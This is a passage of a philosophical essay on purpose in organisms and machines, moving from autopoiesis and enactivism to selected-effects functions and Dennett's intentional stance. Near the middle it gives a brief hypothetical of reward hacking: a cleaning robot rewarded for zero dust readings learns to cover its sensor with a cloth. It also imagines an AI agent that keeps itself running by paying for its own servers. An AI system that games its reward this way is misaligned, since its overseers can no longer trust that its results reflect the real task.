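It also fits badly with the rest of the theory. When a bacterium swims towards food, its movement changes what it senses, which changes how it swims, so its feedback runs through the water. By the rule about M and M′, we should be talking about a machine made of bacterium and water. Yet under the theory, the bacterium also determines its own boundary. Villalobos and Ward would answer that the bacterium has a physical boundary, but that its loop of sensing and moving extends beyond it. They quote Maturana's later remark that for a living system, operating as a closed system, "there is no inside or outside". This answer is consistent, but it leaves the bacterium with one boundary that is a matter of fact and another that is up to us, and someone would have to explain why purpose depends on the one that is up to us.

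### What purpose talk is still good for

Maturana and Varela accept talk of purposes as a useful shorthand. If I tell you that the box on the wall keeps the room at 20 degrees, I don't have to describe the strip, the contact and the valve, because you can work out roughly what such a box must contain. In their words, we induce the listener to "invent the machine". Talk of purposes also speeds up prediction. An observer predicts a machine's future state by imagining its successive states faster than the machine goes through them, and words like "in order to" let a listener skip most of those steps.

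For Maturana and Varela, any machine, part or process that follows a predictable course can have a purpose if an observer puts it in a suitable context. A candle burns down at a steady rate, so somebody can use it as a clock. They can even accept that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, because they consider that goal a fact about the person describing the rock.

The 1972 essay had treated genetic coding, like purpose, as an observer's notion that matches no process in the cell. Whitaker reports that by 1979 Varela worried that insisting strictly on mechanical description might be dogmatic. He allowed biologists to say, as shorthand, that three bases "encode" an amino acid, as long as the phrase abbreviates a chain of reactions that regularly occurs within the cell.

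The same condition would allow some talk of purpose. "The bacterium makes this enzyme to digest milk sugar" can also abbreviate a regular chain of reactions in the cell, while "the candle burns to tell the time" abbreviates nothing in the candle. Facts about the system would then make some ascriptions of purpose better than others, which is much of what a realist about purpose wants.

### Who picks out the organization?

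If purpose belongs to the observer because he chooses the context, organization may belong to him too, because he chooses which relations between parts count as organization. When we describe what makes something a car, we include how the engine connects to the wheels and leave out how far the seats are from the ashtray. We probably couldn't make that choice without knowing that cars are for driving.

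The British cybernetician Stafford Beer gives a similar example in his preface to "Autopoiesis". Two men push a car up to another car, connect the batteries, start the engine and run it hard in neutral. Anyone who knows about cars can guess what they are doing. An observer who doesn't might record a system whose input is movement and whose output is hot radiator water.

In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana concedes that an observer can abstract different organizations from the same structure. He still thinks organization has a stronger claim than purpose to belong to the system. Distinguishing a thing from its background means specifying a procedure that separates the two, and the procedure works whether an observer or something else carries it out. A cell's membrane, for example, separates the cell from the surrounding water whether or not anyone observes it. The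 cell's relations to its context, by contrast, play no part in how its components make it up.

This is a good answer for the cell, but it also supports the feedback account. An engineer can test what a thermostat controls by cooling its sensor, and a branch that falls through the window on a cold night cools the sensor just as well.

Maturana also placed much besides purpose in the domain of description. He regretted having written about causal relations in an earlier essay, since he now said that causality belongs there too. He had already held that pointing to any property implies an observer. In his 1980 introduction, he even lists the contrast between autonomy and control among those that exist only in our cognition, although the essay it introduces rests on the autonomy of living things. This weakens the case against purpose in particular, because someone could accept all of it and still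 think that bacteria have purposes in the same sense that heat causes water to boil.

### Maintenance without a goal

In 1970 Maturana wrote that the function of life's circular organization is to produce and maintain that same organization. Two years later, he and Varela rejected the word "function" in their essay but kept a similar idea, that an autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organization. This sounds very much like a purpose. Even Beer, who was delighted that the essay destroyed teleology, wrote in his preface that a human being's identity "alone is his 'purpose'".

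Maturana and Varela can reply that a cell would disintegrate if it underwent a change incompatible with its organization. Every change in a cell that still exists has therefore been compatible with its organization, and "subordinated" need not mean more than that. Similarly, a ship still afloat has survived all its voyages, but nobody concludes that it made them in order to stay afloat.

But in this sense a pebble also subordinates its changes to remaining a pebble. Cells do more, as Maturana and Varela acknowledge when they write of cells' active compensation of deformations. One page after calling living systems purposeless, they say that an autopoietic machine keeps its organization constant by controlling variables that disturbances can displace, and by specifying the values around which it maintains them. A first-order cybernetician could fairly say that these controlled variables and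 reference values are all he meant by a goal.

A cell differs from a thermostat in one way that favours Maturana and Varela. A thermostat's error comes in degrees, and the device acts to reduce it. Organization, as they define it, is either present or absent, so the cell has no degrees of error to reduce, and a cell that has lost its organization is dead. So although they call organization the "fundamental variable" that a cell keeps constant, it isn't a controlled variable like temperature. Feedback goals are easier to find in quantities such as the cell's acidity or salt balance. On the feedback account, an organism could have many small goals of this kind without having the goal of staying alive.

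### From the mechanism to the system

Even if purpose is not found among the processes inside a cell, it doesn't follow that the cell has no purpose. Some facts about a thing concern its relations to other things and don't depend on an observer. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, although nothing in his body changes, and he is an uncle even if nobody has noticed. Maturana and Varela need to show that purpose, unlike being an uncle, depends on an observer. Showing that purposes involve a wider context isn't enough, because many contexts exist whether or not an observer supplies them.

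Maturana and Varela concede more about functions than their conclusion suggests. They accept that the causal connections between a part and the state of the whole may be as direct as you like, and attribute only the implication of design to the observer. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks a heart is meant to pump blood. But a biologist who says that pumping is the heart's function may mean only that it helps keep the animal alive, which was true before any biologist described it.

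Maturana and Varela also qualify their conclusion, saying that living systems are purposeless "as physical autopoietic machines". This leaves open whether living systems have purposes under another description, just as a banknote is worth almost nothing as a piece of paper but has value as money.

### The authors' own aims

The qualification matters for Maturana and Varela themselves, who are living systems and state their purpose in the introduction to their essay. Later they ask how one could know whether they have attained their aim. They see the difficulty but address it only briefly, remarking that some organisms "may even appear capable of specifying some purpose in advance" and giving themselves as the example.

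The observer must actually have aims, not just appear to have them, because on Maturana and Varela's account a machine gets its purpose from an observer who puts it to some use, or at least considers it in some context. If the observer only appears to have aims, he only appears to put anything to use. If his aims exist only because another observer ascribes them to him, we can ask where that observer's aims came from.

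Maturana and Varela could make a stronger case from another of their remarks, that purpose belongs to our discourse about our actions. People can say what they are trying to do and then hold themselves to it. On this view they have purposes as speakers, even if they have none as networks of chemical reactions. But Maturana also insists that the observer is a living system, and that whatever applies to living systems applies to the observer too. Some living systems would then have purposes of their own, and Maturana and Varela would have to explain why only those that can talk have them.

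Gordon Pask and von Foerster also start from observers who can state their purposes. An observer who says that a thermostat is there to keep the house warm makes what von Foerster calls a first-order stipulation. If he states his own purpose, he makes a second-order stipulation, and no further observer is needed because the person who states the purpose is the one who has it.

Von Foerster cared about this for a moral reason. He warned that if people don't stipulate their own purposes, somebody else will do it for them, and they will have an excuse to say they only obeyed orders. He doesn't discuss whether bacteria have purposes, but his warning makes little sense if people have none, so he can accept the conclusion of "Autopoiesis" only with its qualification.

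### Beer's maxim and von Glasersfeld's defence of feedback

Beer agreed with Maturana and Varela that purpose is a mental construct the observer brings in, but he thought observers could assign purposes well or badly. His best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does, so a good observer infers it from the system's actions and not from what its managers say. The trade magazine Quality Digest explains that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

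The maxim is useful advice for anyone judging an organization by its mission statement, but as an account of purpose it makes lasting failure impossible. A thermostat with a stuck switch overheats the house every day. By the maxim, overheating the house is its purpose, so it is succeeding. The patient with a damaged cerebellum, who spills the water whenever he tries to drink, would have the purpose of spilling it. To say that something has gone wrong in these cases, we need a standard other than what the system does.

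Ernst von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* explains that Pask spoke of a purpose "for" a system when a designer prescribes it and a purpose "of" a system when an observer describes it. If somebody who is tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter, lighting cigarettes is the purpose for it. Archaeologists who dig up an unknown object and find that it makes a flame may describe this as the purpose of the object. Pask added that a system with a purpose for it also has a purpose "in" it. A lighter that no longer lights can therefore be a failure, because its designer's purpose doesn't change when it breaks.

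As a constructivist, von Glasersfeld thought we construct our knowledge from experience and cannot check it against a world beyond experience. He gave the observer as large a role as Maturana did, but he defended feedback teleology. He argued that a thermostat's reference value is inside the device and the user sets it, so it is legitimate to speak of a purpose in the mechanism. A prisoner planning an escape sets his own reference values, which he constructs from past experience, and each step of the plan has an intermediate goal.

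If this is right, at least one part of a purpose, the setting of the dial, is a state of a component and doesn't come from a wider context. Maturana and Varela accept that cells contain enzymes, even though "enzyme" is our name for what a molecule does. They could object that the dial is just a piece of metal and that "reference value" is our name for what it does, but that objection would apply equally to enzymes.

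Von Glasersfeld also quotes Maturana's 1970 statement that a living system "repeats only that which works", and asks what "works" means. In evolution it means only that the organism survives. But a toddler who survives burning a finger on a hot stove still avoids the stove afterwards. Von Glasersfeld argues that the child must in some way count the burn as bad, or there would be no reason to avoid the stove. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* concludes that explaining this requires a notion of value, however elementary or unconscious, and that this value belongs to the organism, not to an observer. Varela later changed his mind too, and came to think that organisms have purposes of their own.

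## Theories that put purpose back into organisms and deny it to machines

Varela changed his mind in stages. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) still explained organisms by the processes inside them and accepted talk of codes as shorthand for those processes. Whitaker reports that the book also treats autonomy and control as complementary descriptions of one system, which observers choose between according to their needs. A biologist who wants to know how a yeast cell stays alive describes a network that keeps producing itself. A baker can correctly describe the same cell as a device that turns sugar into gas to raise dough, but the purpose in that description is the baker's.

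In *The Creative Circle*, Varela compared a dog with a car. When his car wouldn't start, he might be tempted to think it was angry with him, but he would dismiss the idea because people had designed the car. Nobody designed the dog, he wrote, and we can't easily agree on what it is for. Shepherds might object that they have bred collies to herd sheep for centuries. But a collie that dodges a kick isn't doing so for the breeder, and neither of the 1979 descriptions specifies whom it is doing so for.

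Weber and Varela (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that organisms are subjects with real purposes. In their view, an organism's most basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and this gives rise to the purpose of making sense of its surroundings by treating some things as good for it and others as bad.

### What they took from Kant and Jonas

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant rejected explanations that treat one natural thing as made for the use of another, such as rivers for navigation, but he called organisms natural purposes because each is in a sense both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. In a watch, one wheel drives another but doesn't make it, and the purpose of the whole lies with the person who uses it to tell the time.

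This is close to autopoiesis, as Weber and Varela point out. But Kant concluded only that human minds cannot help judging organisms to have purposes, and cannot find out what lies behind the appearance. Weber and Varela think he was leaning towards real purposes, partly because his last notes trace our knowledge of forces to what we do with our own bodies. *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* gives a reason for caution, since Kant repeatedly denied that we can legitimately explain living things by purposes and left open the possibility that mere mechanism produces them. Weber and Varela say that they go beyond Kant, so they need arguments that he didn't supply.

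The philosopher Hans Jonas offers two arguments for purpose in organisms, one of which starts from metabolism. A stone lasts if nothing disturbs it, but an organism must keep taking in matter and passing it out again to exist, and it can fail. Jonas infers that the organism's existence is a concern for it, and suggests that value entered an indifferent universe through mortality.

The other argument starts from our own experience of wanting to go on living. Jonas thinks that because we are alive too, we can recognize the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Villalobos and Ward call this an existentialist attitude to life and contrast it with the naturalism of Maturana, who makes the same assumptions about organisms that we make about rivers and lightning.

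The argument from experience proves less than it seems to, because the only striving we know from the inside is conscious. Evan Thompson, a philosopher who worked with Varela and defends the 2002 position, holds in *Life and mind* (2004) that a cell can make sense of its surroundings without being conscious. If so, whatever the bacterium has is not quite the striving we know in ourselves, and the case for its having purpose rests mostly on metabolism.

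### A bacterium in sugar

Thompson sets out the argument from metabolism in five steps. A living cell is an autopoietic system. It becomes an individual, or self, by producing itself. A self has a world of things that matter to it, not just a physical environment. The cell makes sense of its environment by being attracted to some parts and repelled by others. This sense-making is already a minimal form of cognition.

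His example, taken from Varela, is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium alternates between swimming straight and tumbling, which points it in a random new direction. If its receptors detect rising sugar, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, for two seconds at a time when sugar is rising and one second when sugar is falling. If half its runs go towards the sugar and half go away, each pair of opposite runs takes it 20 micrometres nearer to the sugar, although it never aims at anything.

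So far this is a feedback loop like those described in 1943. Thompson adds that the sugar is food, and that its molecular structure alone doesn't make it food. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that uses it. On his view, the bacterium's activity therefore gives sucrose a significance that physics and chemistry don't describe.

Villalobos and Ward reply with the example of a candle flame. The flame needs oxygen to keep burning, while nitrogen does nothing for it. The flame and the surrounding gases also alter each other, rather like the bacterium's loop of moving and sensing. Yet nobody thinks that oxygen is valuable to the flame or that the flame seeks it. They argue that neither a closed loop nor a selective dependence on the surroundings is enough for purpose. The two might be enough together, but enactivists would then need to explain why.

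Experiments on real bacteria raise a further difficulty. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Normal *E. coli* also swims towards D-fucose, a similar sugar that does not feed it. D-fucose is valuable to the bacterium if a sugar's value comes from attracting it, but swimming towards D-fucose is a mistake if the value comes from metabolism. Enactivists should prefer metabolism, since it ought to be possible to fail at a purpose. But the sugar's value is then a fact about the cell's chemistry that its swimming may not track, and it is less clear that the cell is making sense of anything when it swims.

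### Di Paolo's objection and his remedy

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo accepted that organisms have purposes but thought that autopoiesis could not explain them. In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), he objected that autopoiesis does not come in degrees. A cell about to starve is as autopoietic as one with full reserves, so the definition gives no basis for saying that the starving cell is worse off or that reaching sugar would be an improvement.

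His remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect which of its present tendencies are taking it towards the limit of its own survival, and it acts to reverse them before it gets there. Suppose a cell dies once its energy store drops below 10 units, and that it has 30 units and is losing 2 a minute. A cell without adaptivity carries on as before and dies soon after ten minutes unless it drifts into food. An adaptive cell might respond at 16 units by shutting down processes that use a lot of energy. With adaptivity, a cell can be doing badly while still alive, and it can act to improve its condition.

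García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, reports that Di Paolo wanted to reach this result in purely descriptive terms, without assuming purposes at the start. That is an advantage over Weber and Varela, who write of life's "yes" to itself and so only describe what they need to explain.

Experimenters can also look for adaptivity. The sugar-seeking described above is a doubtful case because it responds to sugar outside the cell, not to the state of the cell's reserves. *E. coli* has another receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy metabolism, and swimming guided by Aer fits Di Paolo's definition much better.

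But adaptivity is itself a kind of negative feedback. It differs from a thermostat's feedback in the variable it controls, which is how close the system is to ceasing to exist rather than the temperature of a room. Di Paolo therefore still needs to explain why regulating that variable creates a purpose when regulating others doesn't.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and other philosophers of biology give a reason that does not mention concern. They find Weber and Varela's talk of "significance" and "valence" anthropomorphic. Their theory, the organizational account, starts from constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up while the process lasts. A pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a reaction.

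In a living thing, each constraint depends on others for its upkeep and helps maintain others. A bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes close together, some enzymes make the fats that repair the membrane, and proteins in the membrane let in the raw materials. The membrane therefore maintains itself indirectly, by contributing to the network that maintains it. This mutual dependence is called closure of constraints, though the cell itself stays open to a constant flow of energy and matter.

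Closure is supposed to yield purpose because a part's effects help to explain why the part exists. The membrane is there partly because it holds the enzymes together, since without that effect it would soon be gone. Explanations by purpose work in this way, and here every cause still comes before its effect. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* takes this to be the account's advance on Kant, for whom mechanism and purpose led to a contradiction, since closure puts both into a single network of causes.

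The account also has an answer to the candle objection. A flame helps to maintain the conditions for its own burning, but it has no set of parts that produce and repair one another. This difference is real but may be one of degree. García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and Bich are reluctantly willing to count structures like flames as determining themselves, which would suggest that a flame has a very simple purpose. Readers who found the candle a decisive objection to Thompson will therefore still have reason to object to this account.

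García-Valdecasas objects instead that closure leaves out who benefits. In his example, three molecules are in a solution, where A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set keeps reproducing itself, but nothing benefits, because the result is only more molecules. He also borrows the philosopher Peter Hacker's point that one thing can be necessary for another without existing for its sake, as hearts are necessary for heart attacks but don't exist to cause them.

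The heart attacks are not much of a problem for the organizational account, because they do nothing to maintain the heart. The lack of a beneficiary is a more serious objection. The account already provides benefit if the word only means "helps the system to last". If it means more than that, García-Valdecasas has to say what without appealing to purpose, which would be circular. He recognizes the risk of circularity and replies that any theory of purpose has to explain benefit somehow. That is true, but a defender of Maturana could say that an observer's judgement explains it.

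### Why machines are said to have nothing at stake

Most of these theories also supply a reason for denying that present machines have purposes of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to keep itself in existence by its own activity.
3. Present machines do not have to do this.
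4. So present machines have no purposes of their own.

The thermostat shows the argument's appeal because it doesn't have to keep working to continue existing, whereas a mouse dies if its body stops working. If the room freezes, the people in it suffer but the thermostat doesn't, and its owner can switch it off in April and find it intact in October.

Enactivists sometimes also contrast living things, which determine their own activity, with machines, which people control from outside. Thompson's later book uses a bank machine as its example. Villalobos and Ward, following Maturana, reply that every physical system responds according to its own structure. Pressing a button triggers a tape recorder, but the recorder's structure determines how it responds, and it won't play if the motor is broken. Since every physical system is self-determining in this sense, the case for denying purpose to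 machines has to rest on self-maintenance.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where metabolism practically stops and technicians do all the maintenance. Thompson writes that stasis means death for an organism, yet many of these embryos later grow into healthy children. An enactivist can plausibly reply that a frozen embryo has no purposes until it thaws. But then an individual can survive an interruption in its self-maintenance, and it is harder to deny that a machine has purposes just because somebody can switch it off and on again.

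A robot vacuum cleaner might return to its dock when its battery falls to 15 per cent. If a flat battery is the limit of its survival, the robot is adaptive, because it detects that it is approaching the limit and turns back. A natural objection is that a flat battery does the robot no harm, since its owner can carry it to the dock. The maker could meet this objection by adding a circuit that melts the electronics if the charge reaches zero. The robot would then have to recharge in order to exist, but it would be odd if the maker had given it a purpose of its own by adding a way to destroy it.

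Enactivists will say that the altered robot still doesn't produce its own parts. They are right, but then being in danger isn't enough for purpose, and they have to explain what self-production adds. Their best explanation probably comes from Jonas. An organism's activity produces the thing that is in danger, so the organism and its effort to survive are one process. In the robot's case, somebody has added a threat to a finished machine.

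On this view, a system designed by humans can still have a purpose, and artificial protocells make good test cases. In the early 1990s, Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich made soap molecules that gather into tiny spheres, which speed up the reaction that produces more soap. The spheres come close to meeting Thompson's criteria for autopoiesis, so he might have to accept that they have a minimal self. Di Paolo would not have to, because the spheres do nothing to avoid their own destruction.

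García-Valdecasas prefers a hypothetical protocell, the "autogen" of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Some of its molecules help to produce one another, like A, B and C above, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell that encloses them. The shell stops the reactions before they use up their raw materials, and when something breaks it open, the reactions restart and build a new shell. A flame, by contrast, burns its fuel as fast as conditions allow, and so goes out sooner. For García-Valdecasas, purpose begins when two processes limit each other in this way. The autogen would be harder to destroy than a flame, but it is less clear that it repairs itself for its own sake, since a chipped crystal also regrows in the right solution.

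Language models seem to be an easy case for the argument. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued from an enactivist position in 2024 that these models lack the bodies, precariousness and participation in a shared life that human speakers have. The numbers that make up a trained model stay the same whether its answers are good or bad, and engineers keep the servers running. A company may withdraw a model that disappoints its users, so the model's survival does depend on what it does, but only in the way that any commercial product's survival depends on its sales.

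An AI agent that sold its services, paid for its own servers and moved to new ones when a provider closed would be harder to judge, because its activity would keep it in existence. According to Whitaker, Varela's 1979 notion of autonomy was wider than autopoiesis. It required processes that depend on one another and form a unit in whatever domain they exist in, but not the production of physical components. The agent might qualify as autonomous by that standard. Weber and Varela could still exclude it because it has no metabolism, but they would need to explain why self-maintenance has to be chemical.

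### Purpose as a matter of history

In the selected-effects theory of function, purpose depends on a thing's past, whereas in all these other theories it depends on what a system is doing now. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why they are there, so only pumping is their function.

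Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample. A hose in a laboratory leaks a gas that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak is there because it knocks people out, but that isn't its function. In Ruth Millikan's version, published in 1984, a thing has a function, roughly, if its ancestors had a certain effect and that effect helps to explain why they were copied. This rules out the leak, which has no ancestors. The bacterium's sugar receptors qualify because their ancestors spread by leading cells to sugars that fed them. When the bacterium swims towards D-fucose, its receptors are therefore failing to perform their function.

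History therefore gives a standard that a system can fall short of, and a biologist can investigate it without asking what matters to a bacterium. But under this theory, two identical things can differ in function. If lightning struck a pond and by chance assembled a perfect copy of *E. coli*, the copy would swim to sugar and feed, but its receptors would have no function. García-Valdecasas reports that Moreno and Mossio reject the theory as inadequate, although they keep its idea that a function should help to explain why a trait exists. They also want functions to concern what a trait contributes now, and by their account the copy would have functions from its first moment.

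The verdicts reverse for trained machines. A network that plays chess does nothing to maintain itself, but engineers kept changes that won games and discarded changes that lost them. A pattern in the network that protects the king is there because it does so, which makes protecting the king its function by Wright's formula. Millikan's version fits most easily when training copies the best of many competing networks and varies the copies. It fits less well with the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts a single network, because nothing is copied. Justin Garson has since widened the theory to cover things that compete to be retained, such as connections in the brain, but it is debatable whether a network's adjustments compete in that sense.

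A function acquired in training may not match what the engineers wanted. Suppose they reward a cleaning robot whenever its dust sensor reads zero, and it learns to hold a cloth over the sensor. The robot has this habit because it produced zero readings, so on Wright's account the habit's function is to produce zero readings, even though the engineers wanted a clean floor.

An enactivist could accept all of this and still say that the function is not the robot's own purpose, because the robot gains nothing from a zero reading. But a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so she gains nothing from stinging either. An enactivist might reply that the purpose belongs to the colony, which does maintain itself. A selected-effects theorist doesn't need to attribute the purpose to the colony, because stinging spread by protecting the bees' relatives. But this explains what the sting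 is for without showing that the bee wants anything.

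## Dennett's intentional stance

In his theory, Daniel Dennett asks how well we can predict a system by supposing that it wants things. He doesn't ask how the system came to exist or whether it has to keep itself alive.

### One chess computer, three ways to predict it

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. Suppose she has just moved her queen to a square where the computer's bishop can take it.

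From the physical stance, she would measure the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to trace the effects of her keystroke until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions herself. She could ignore what the machine is made of, but she would have to assume that each part works as designed. If the program counts nine points for a queen and three for a bishop, she could work out from the scores that it will take the queen. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

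A chess player who takes the intentional stance toward a computer opponent assumes that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose the best move it can find. She therefore expects it to take her queen if it can, unless that would let her checkmate it. She doesn't need to know anything about the program. Her prediction may be wrong if the computer plays badly. She often can't single out one best move, but Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that usually only about half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit.

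Richard Taylor's suspicion about the torpedo applies here too, because she infers the computer's goal from what people use chess computers for. But if somebody had programmed the machine to lose as quickly as possible, it would leave her queen alone and give away its own pieces, and she would soon change her mind. Dennett thought we could even start without such knowledge. On a distant planet, we could find out what feeds and endangers the inhabitants, assume that natural selection has made them good at coping, and predict that they will seek the food and avoid the dangers.

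In 1971 Dennett said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that doubts about whether a computer really has beliefs were misplaced. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that to have beliefs and desires just is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The word "voluminously" excludes systems for which the strategy yields the same prediction over and over. A system has a particular belief if that belief occurs in the most predictive interpretation of the system, and the same presumably holds for its goals. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would predict the system's behaviour is an objective fact.

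### When is a pattern real?

If the strategy works, there must be some pattern in the behaviour for it to exploit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has thought of that description.

His example is a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. Listing each dot as black or white takes 900 bits. If every row runs ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, a short rule can replace the list. If some dots are wrong, we can keep the rule and add a record of the exceptions. When a share p of the dots is wrong, the most economical record takes about

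900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose that stating the rule takes 40 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the whole description takes about 113 bits. If 25 per cent are wrong, it takes about 770, which is still shorter than the list. If half are wrong, it takes 940, which is longer than the list, so there is no longer a pattern. A pattern can therefore be real and very noisy, as people's goals would have to be if they are patterns in what people do.

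Dennett then turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. In principle, one could build a computer from such parts, using about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer using only the rule would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks to find the next move. If she realizes that the grid is playing chess and can read streams of gliders as moves, she can predict the next move by working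 out White's best move in her head. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But everything in this world is visible, so she isn't guessing at something hidden behind the cells.

Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, but his pattern takes longer to apply. Suppose they bet a pound a time at even odds, and Jones is right 67 per cent of the time and Brown 95 per cent. Jones gains 34 pence a bet on average and Brown 90. If Jones can place three bets while Brown places one, Jones makes more money. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that he would not be making money if it were an illusion.

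An observer's interests determine which pattern to use, but not whether betting on it makes money. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them to others.

### What someone who refuses the stance misses

Dennett agrees with Maturana and Varela that we find goals only from a certain standpoint, and denies that goals therefore explain nothing. Maturana and Varela accepted that talk of purposes speeds up prediction, but treated this as a convenience for observers. Dennett thinks the predictions would be wrong unless the behaviour had the pattern they rely on. Someone who refuses to take the intentional stance towards the chess computer can't make some predictions that her friends can, and has to "accept its checkmates".

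Maturana could answer that this only shows how slow people are at physics. Robert Nozick put a similar objection to Dennett, imagining Martians who could predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But unless they see him as placing an order, they will miss that countless other movements, even by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

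This reply doesn't quite work, because the Martians could calculate each of those other cases too. They would miss what the cases have in common, but Maturana could say that a common description is just what he means by an observer's convenience.

Dennett has a better argument in a footnote about a restaurant with a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing what passers-by take the sign to mean affects the crowd far more than changing the colour of the letters. Scientists look for causes by varying one thing at a time, and here what people believe and want makes the difference. Their beliefs and desires therefore explain the crowd in the ordinary sense, even though a list of the chemical reactions in anyone's brain would not include a belief.

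The account also helps explain the observer's own aims, which Maturana and Varela had trouble fitting into theirs. Dennett thinks the pattern in an intelligent creature's behaviour exists whether or not anyone describes it, so an observer can have aims without a second observer to ascribe them.

### Lecterns, thermostats and lookup tables

Dennett himself raises the objection that the intentional stance could be applied to anything. We could treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

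The test in "Real Patterns" gives a better answer than that one, which seems to depend on what we happen to know. "The lectern won't move" is shorter than the story about civilization and predicts just as much. Likewise, we can predict that the rock will roll downhill without adding that it wants to.

The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern. Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Yet the rule "boiler on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5" predicts everything that those beliefs and desires predict, and it is no longer than a list of them. By the standard that excludes the lectern, we don't need to attribute goals to the thermostat either.

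Dennett considers what happens when we improve a simple thermostat. The simple device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so little about it is specific to heat. Suppose we give it an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It now has more ways of keeping the room warm than we could list in advance, so the practical way to predict what it will do is from its goal. It also becomes very hard to use for anything else without rebuilding it. Dennett sees no single moment in this process at which the device starts to have real beliefs.

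An enactivist will say that the improved thermostat still has nothing at stake. Dennett can reply that a stake matters to his account only if it changes what the thermostat does. They disagree about what it is to have a goal, and an experiment on the thermostat probably couldn't settle that.

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that seems to pass any test of behaviour without thinking, and said that it has the intelligence of a toaster. The machine stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length, and only looks up the right one.

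In chess, if an opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a table with a reply to every possible sequence of 40 opposing moves needs about 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, entries. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. In "True Believers" Dennett makes a related point about brains, which somehow cope with an almost unlimited range of situations using a finite number of cells. Anything that does this must have a compact way of producing its responses. So if treating a system as having goals lets us predict its behavior in a wide range of situations, that is good evidence about what is inside it, even if its internal workings are not what make it have goals.

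But Dennett is explaining what it is to have beliefs and desires, so a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample. He might say, as Block does, that the intelligence belongs to the people who compiled the table, but then he would be appealing to the machine's origin, which he had said doesn't matter. He seems committed to saying that the chess table wants to win.

It isn't so absurd to say that the table has a goal, because its replies steer the game towards checkmate whatever the opponent does within the forty moves. Block's example is a stronger objection to the idea that the table thinks. Someone who believes that a goal is an internal state will still object that nothing in the table represents checkmate, since it contains only replies.

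### As-if goals

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguished a person's thirst from that of a "thirsty" lawn. The person's thirst has intrinsic intentionality, meaning that it is really directed at something, whatever anyone says about it. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, because it merely behaves as if it were thirsty. Searle warned that if as-if intentionality were enough for having a mind, everything would have one, since even water flowing downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

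Dennett can distinguish a thirsty person from a "thirsty" lawn without appealing to anything intrinsic to them. If Anna is thirsty, we can predict that she will go to the kitchen, try the bathroom if the kitchen tap is broken, accept a glass of juice instead, and stop drinking after a while. Calling the lawn thirsty predicts only that it will go green if watered, which we could also predict by calling it dry.

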